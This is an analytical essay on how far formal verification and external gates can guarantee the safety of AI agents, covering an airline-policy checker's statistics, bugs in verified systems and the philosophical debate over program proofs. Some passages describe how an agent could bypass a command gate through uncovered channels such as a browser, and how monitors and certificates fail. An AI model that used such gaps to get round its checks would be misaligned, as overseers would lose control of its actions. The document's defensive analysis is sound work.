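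An and colleagues measured the effect of human review using the airline refund policy in which two rules had clashed over denied boarding. They compared the rules ARc had generated with a version that people had spent several person-hours revising. The 62 test items came from the policy, a language model and three people. ARc should approve 44 of them and withhold approval from the other 18.

| | Before review | After review |
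|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals, out of 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals, out of 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Measured soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

ARc's verdicts guided the revision. Even after the review, ARc approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

The reviewers also found questions that the policy does not answer. Under the policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes those who took the delayed flight. Another passage covers a death before the day of travel but not one on that day. A reviewer can choose an interpretation, but only the airline can confirm whether it is right. People also determined the expected verdicts for the test items. If they misread a clause in the same way as the reviewers, the mistaken rule would pass the test.

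The 100% rests on 18 items, since a wrong approval is possible only where ARc should withhold approval. If its true rate of wrong approvals on such items is r, the chance of seeing none in 18 independent items is (1 − r)^18. This chance falls to 5% only when r reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15.3%

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a checker that approves about one wrong answer in seven. Before the review, ARc had approved two of the 18, or 11.1% (the paper prints 8.7%, which does not match its counts). If the review had left that rate unchanged, a new set of 18 items would still produce no wrong approvals about one time in eight.

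Even this calculation is generous, because the reviewers ran some of the test items while revising the rules and held back only about a third. If that third included six of the 18 items, the result on those six would be compatible with a wrong-approval rate of up to 39%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a company would need to test 299 new items of this kind and find no wrong approvals.

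## What the proof assumes and leaves out

Even if reviewers have confirmed that every stored rule means what the airline intended, a proof that the gate enforces these rules still depends on assumptions. It shows that if those assumptions are true, no forbidden change reaches the booking system. The assumptions make up the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system.

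### Conditions outside the proof

For the airline's gate, the argument runs:

every command passes the gate AND the facts are true AND the gate and its software work → no command breaks a stored rule

To conclude that some kind of harm never happens, the airline also needs the stored rules to forbid everything that would cause it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, calls the condition that every command passes the gate "complete mediation". If the airline's agent can also open a web browser and log in to the staff website, it could change a basic economy booking there without issuing the command that the gate checks. The airline therefore has to know every channel through which the agent can reach protected data, including files, network connections and stored memories. The gate must also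 withstand whatever the agent sends it, as an operating system must withstand hostile programs.

If a clerk has recorded a basic economy ticket as standard, the gate allows the flight change and the proof remains correct. As with the fake doctor's note, the conclusion follows logically from an incomplete or false account of the case. The facts the gate checks must also still be true when the command runs. If a colleague changes the fare between the gate's lookup and the agent's command, the gate has checked an outdated record.

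The gate depends on the programs that evaluate predicates, the operating system beneath them and the hardware. The rules may not cover the harm. Tether, for example, lets an agent write harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats whether a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem. It also warns that people can undermine any of these conditions. An administrator may grant too many permissions, a developer may leave out a check, and a user may approve a request without understanding it.

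If the first three conditions together rule out a violation, a violation can happen only when at least one of them fails. So

P(violation) ≤ P(a command bypasses the gate) + P(a fact is wrong) + P(the gate or its software fails)

If the gate gets the wrong fare for one command in 1,000 and nothing else fails, up to one command in 1,000 may break the rule. A more rigorous proof cannot lower this figure, because it depends on the airline's records.

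The language model does not appear in the sum. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an untrusted component, so the guarantee holds whether a forbidden proposal comes from manipulation, an ordinary mistake or a goal the developers did not intend. This is the main advantage of an external gate, but it depends on the other conditions. Verified software provides evidence about how such conditions fail, because testers have looked for faults that remained after programmers proved large theorems about it.

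### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data and should look like one machine to the user. The servers follow a protocol for agreeing on the data even when some of them crash or messages arrive late. These protocols are hard to implement, so the developers of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, wrote computer-checked proofs that their implementations were correct.

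Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined these systems for more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment erased stored data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
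| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Five of the 11 involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. In most cases, the verified code relied on something the surrounding code did not provide. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer value.

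One of the crashes occurred in code generated automatically from Verdi's verified source. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory and crashed. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The bugs in the verification tools did not harm the running servers, but they could have let faulty programs pass. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's report on each file. If the prover crashed, the report first gave the number of errors found and then mentioned the crash. The tool stopped reading after the first message, so it could approve any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. This happened in practice because the IronFleet package included incompatible libraries that crashed the prover. A gate can have the same kind of fault if it treats a missing verdict from its solver as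 permission.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server filtered out duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug. They had known that the specification left duplicates out, and they thought the application could handle them. The distinction would hardly matter to a customer who receives or pays a refund twice. The same test is useful for rule banks. A developer disables a protection on purpose and checks whether the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the specification does not require that protection.

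Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals are not directly comparable with those for the verified systems, which are much smaller and have far fewer users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. A verified part can break a proved property only if the code contains an error and the specification or the verifier has a matching fault that hides it, whereas an error in the shim layer can break one by itself.

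### A compiler and an operating-system kernel

A similar pattern appeared in compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a machine. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

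One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. The proof did not cover the front end, the part that reads the source code, and Yang and colleagues found six bugs there. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the version CompCert compiled returned false. Two further bugs came from an incomplete model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the processor's 16-bit field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected.

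CompCert had no bugs in its middle optimization steps, where the other compilers had many. Partly in response to the bug reports, its main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then ran Csmith on the early 2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. According to a reply under Regehr's post *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith later found missing cases that made newer versions stop with an internal error, which is inconvenient but does not produce a wrong program.

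The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish what their proof takes for granted. A kernel is the central program that controls access to memory and hardware. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof relies on the following:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right state.
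- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, information travels only through the channels in the model. Its developers know this to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

This list can shrink. Klein (2009) had to assume that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the source, so proofs there no longer need that assumption. Some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, since a faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change what is in memory.

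Murray and van Oorschot (2018) write in *BP* that such a list lets a security reviewer concentrate on the assumptions and skip the 7,500 lines of C that the seL4 proof covers, but that the assumptions can be hard to find and understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Some assumptions are so natural that nobody writes them down. For example, people who built formal models of computers assumed that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, until researchers showed that activity in neighbouring cells can change it too.

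Proof therefore does not replace testing. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) reports what Gerwin Klein told Paulson: the seL4 team still tests, among other things, the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the kernel's speed and how it works with other software. The team also tests verified functions to confirm that they do what people wanted, not merely what the specification requires.

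In an airline's gate, the equivalent of the shim layer is the code that fetches bookings, reads the agent's commands and passes the verdict to the booking software. Evidence from verified systems suggests testing this code and the specification first, because they are more likely to contain faults than a rule engine with a checked proof.

### Can a proof apply to a physical machine?

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof can establish anything about a program on a real computer. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. On their account, mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it and look for mistakes. Even this process is slow, and a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem published in 1879 stood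 for eleven years. They argued that a proof about a program never gains this kind of trust, because it is long and dull and nobody reads it.

De Millo and colleagues also raised two objections that do not depend on who reads the proof. First, people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. Second, comparing a program with its specification has value only if the two are independent, but in practice programmers revise each in light of the other. They imagined a programmer whose verifier returns the message "VERIFIED", and who then knows that the program is formally correct, but not within what limits it will work or what happens beyond them.

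In a reply printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), Joshua Turner made the point about requirements more precise. The specification must be machine-readable for a verifier to use it, and writing it that way is a kind of programming. The verifier can then show only that two encodings do the same thing, not that either does what people wanted. The airline rules in NOMOS later provided an example: the compiled and hand-written rules agreed on every refusal, but both were too broad.

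Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who also replied, objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, whatever the community believes. He wrote that before proofs, people could only test programs, much as geometers before Euclid could only try a theorem on some diagrams. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport said that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations, but he rejected their conclusions about verification. He thought they had compared a sensible approach to engineering without verification with an extreme view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

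CompCert and seL4 have refuted the prediction by De Millo and colleagues that no verifier would ever approve a real program of any size. A program checks every step of the CompCert and seL4 proofs, so they do not need many human readers. But people have to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one, so the objection about informal requirements still applies.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. He reasoned that a proof can apply to an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical cause of events in a machine, and people can learn how a machine behaves only from experience.

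Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviews the angry debate that followed. Bevier, Smith and Young replied that the gap between mathematics and machine is small if the analysis goes down to logic circuits. They argued that if nobody could use mathematics to describe a physical circuit, physical science would be impossible too. They saw the aim of verification as accurate prediction, not mathematical certainty. Dobson and Randell distinguished the reasons why something is so from the reasons for believing it. They considered a proof of correctness a reason to believe that a program will work, because it rules out certain kinds of error.

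Barwise thought that both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it represents. A theorem is certain for the model, but its usefulness for the machine depends on how accurate the model is. He considered models of computers rather good, but thought it was harder to model the people who use a system and the surroundings in which it works. He noted that many supposed program errors arise because the designers did not foresee a situation or a use.

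Some proofs do literally apply to physical machines. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that a one-step proof can show that any real running program meets a specification that is true whatever happens. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but meeting such a specification gives no protection because it excludes no behaviour. Paulson compares verification with physics, where theorems about simplified models predict eclipses and helped to land people on the moon. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary.

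Fetzer and his critics disagreed less than their tone suggested, because his critics also accepted that a proof depends on how well the model fits. Fetzer (1990) later framed the issue as a choice between an absolute guarantee of performance and evidence that is relative and inconclusive. Much of the dispute was therefore about the word "guarantee". Murray and van Oorschot observe that civil engineers use mathematics in much the same way, yet nobody calls a bridge "formally verified". For a rule bank, the defensible claim is that no command breaks the rules while the listed conditions hold.

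### Guarantees about the wider world

Some researchers want guarantees that cover much more than a booking system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm.

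The case for this approach is that tests cover only some situations, and a capable system may behave differently in others. A certificate covers every situation in the world model, and other people can check the certificate without trusting the system or its developers. Engineers in other dangerous industries already have to estimate the risk of failure before they operate a plant or an aircraft.

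How much a certificate is worth depends on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the model, the probability of harm is at most ε. Let d be the total variation distance between the outcomes the model predicts and those that occur in reality. Then

P(harm in reality) ≤ ε + d

If ε is one in a million but d may be as large as 1%, the proof guarantees only that the risk is no higher than about 1%. Proving a smaller ε would barely lower that bound.

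Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues, in effect, that nobody can make d small, or even measure it, for the most serious threats, because proofs are about symbols and the physical world is too complex to describe in enough detail. Proving that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous to people, for example, would require predicting what any DNA sequence does in the human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply the missing models soon enough. A certificate for a design also does not establish that a particular machine follows the design or that nobody has altered the machine since, so people would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

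A stricter rule can sometimes avoid the need for a detailed model. For example, a gate could let the machine make only sequences that experts consider harmless, and checking a sequence against their list requires no model of the body. But the experts may be wrong about a sequence, and the rule would block much legitimate research. Dickson's objections are much weaker for the airline, because changing a booking means changing a database record. The gate reads the same record, so its world model can be small and accurate.

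By 2026, research had not produced guarantees of the wider kind for agents based on language models. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole plan. The most mature method was monitoring during operation, whose guarantees cover single steps or short sequences. No method was at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while still letting agents do their work. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty. They reviewed work on agents in general and did not assess the 2024 proposal.

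Writing the proofs may no longer be the main obstacle, because a language model can write them, as in Tether. But Dickson's objections concern whether the model of the world is accurate and which effects are acceptable, and a faster prover settles neither. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has the narrower goal of enforcing policies on an agent's actions. It leaves aside existential risk and how to remove deception from models.

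### What the rules reveal about the model

When the airline's gate allows a command, its log can show which rules and facts led the gate to permit it, but not why the model proposed it. The gate's verdict depends only on the conversation, the records and the proposed command, so two models that make the same proposals in the same conversation leave identical logs. This holds even if one model understood the policy and the other misread the customer's request and proposed a permitted change by luck.

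Blocked commands are more informative. If a gate blocks one model far more often than another on the same tasks, the first model is more inclined to break the rules. But the blocks are evidence about the model's behaviour and don't show the reason for it, which could be a misunderstanding, a poor prompt or an unwanted goal.

Constrained decoding can hide even this evidence. In the "eligible" field example, the model gave the wrong value a higher probability than the right one. If the software allows only the right value, the finished record doesn't show this. To detect it, a developer has to save the probabilities from before the mask. The constrained outputs alone may not show whether the model understands the policy.

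A proof that an answer follows from the rules does not show how the chatbot reached it either. When ARc returns the verdict Valid, it lists rules that support the answer, but the chatbot wrote the answer before ARc looked for those rules and may have guessed. In Dobson and Randell's terms, the proof is a reason to believe the answer, but need not be why the chatbot gave it.

The derivation does explain the answer if a logic engine produces that answer, as in the arrangement Dávila Quintero sketches. Suppose a customer asks to move a basic economy flight, and the engine derives "not permitted" from the fare and the rule about basic economy. Removing that rule would change the answer, because the engine could no longer derive the refusal. If a checker instead reviewed a draft written by the model, removing the rule might change the checker's verdict but not the draft.

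The explanation covers only how the engine gets from query to result, not how the model translates the customer's question into the query or the result into a reply. If the model turns "Can I move to a better cabin?" into a query about changing flights, the engine correctly explains why a flight change is refused, though the customer asked about an upgrade. The model may also turn "not permitted" into "not permitted without a fee" when it writes the reply. To explain the whole answer, someone has to compare the query with the customer's words and the reply with the engine's result.

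A language model may have written the rule. People can check such a rule without trusting the model, but the derivation does not show why the model chose it. The basic-economy rule in NOMOS would produce a clear derivation for refusing a cabin change that the policy allows.

A clean record behind a gate is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave well without one. A company that removes the gate, or gives the agent a tool that the gate does not cover, needs separate evidence about the model.
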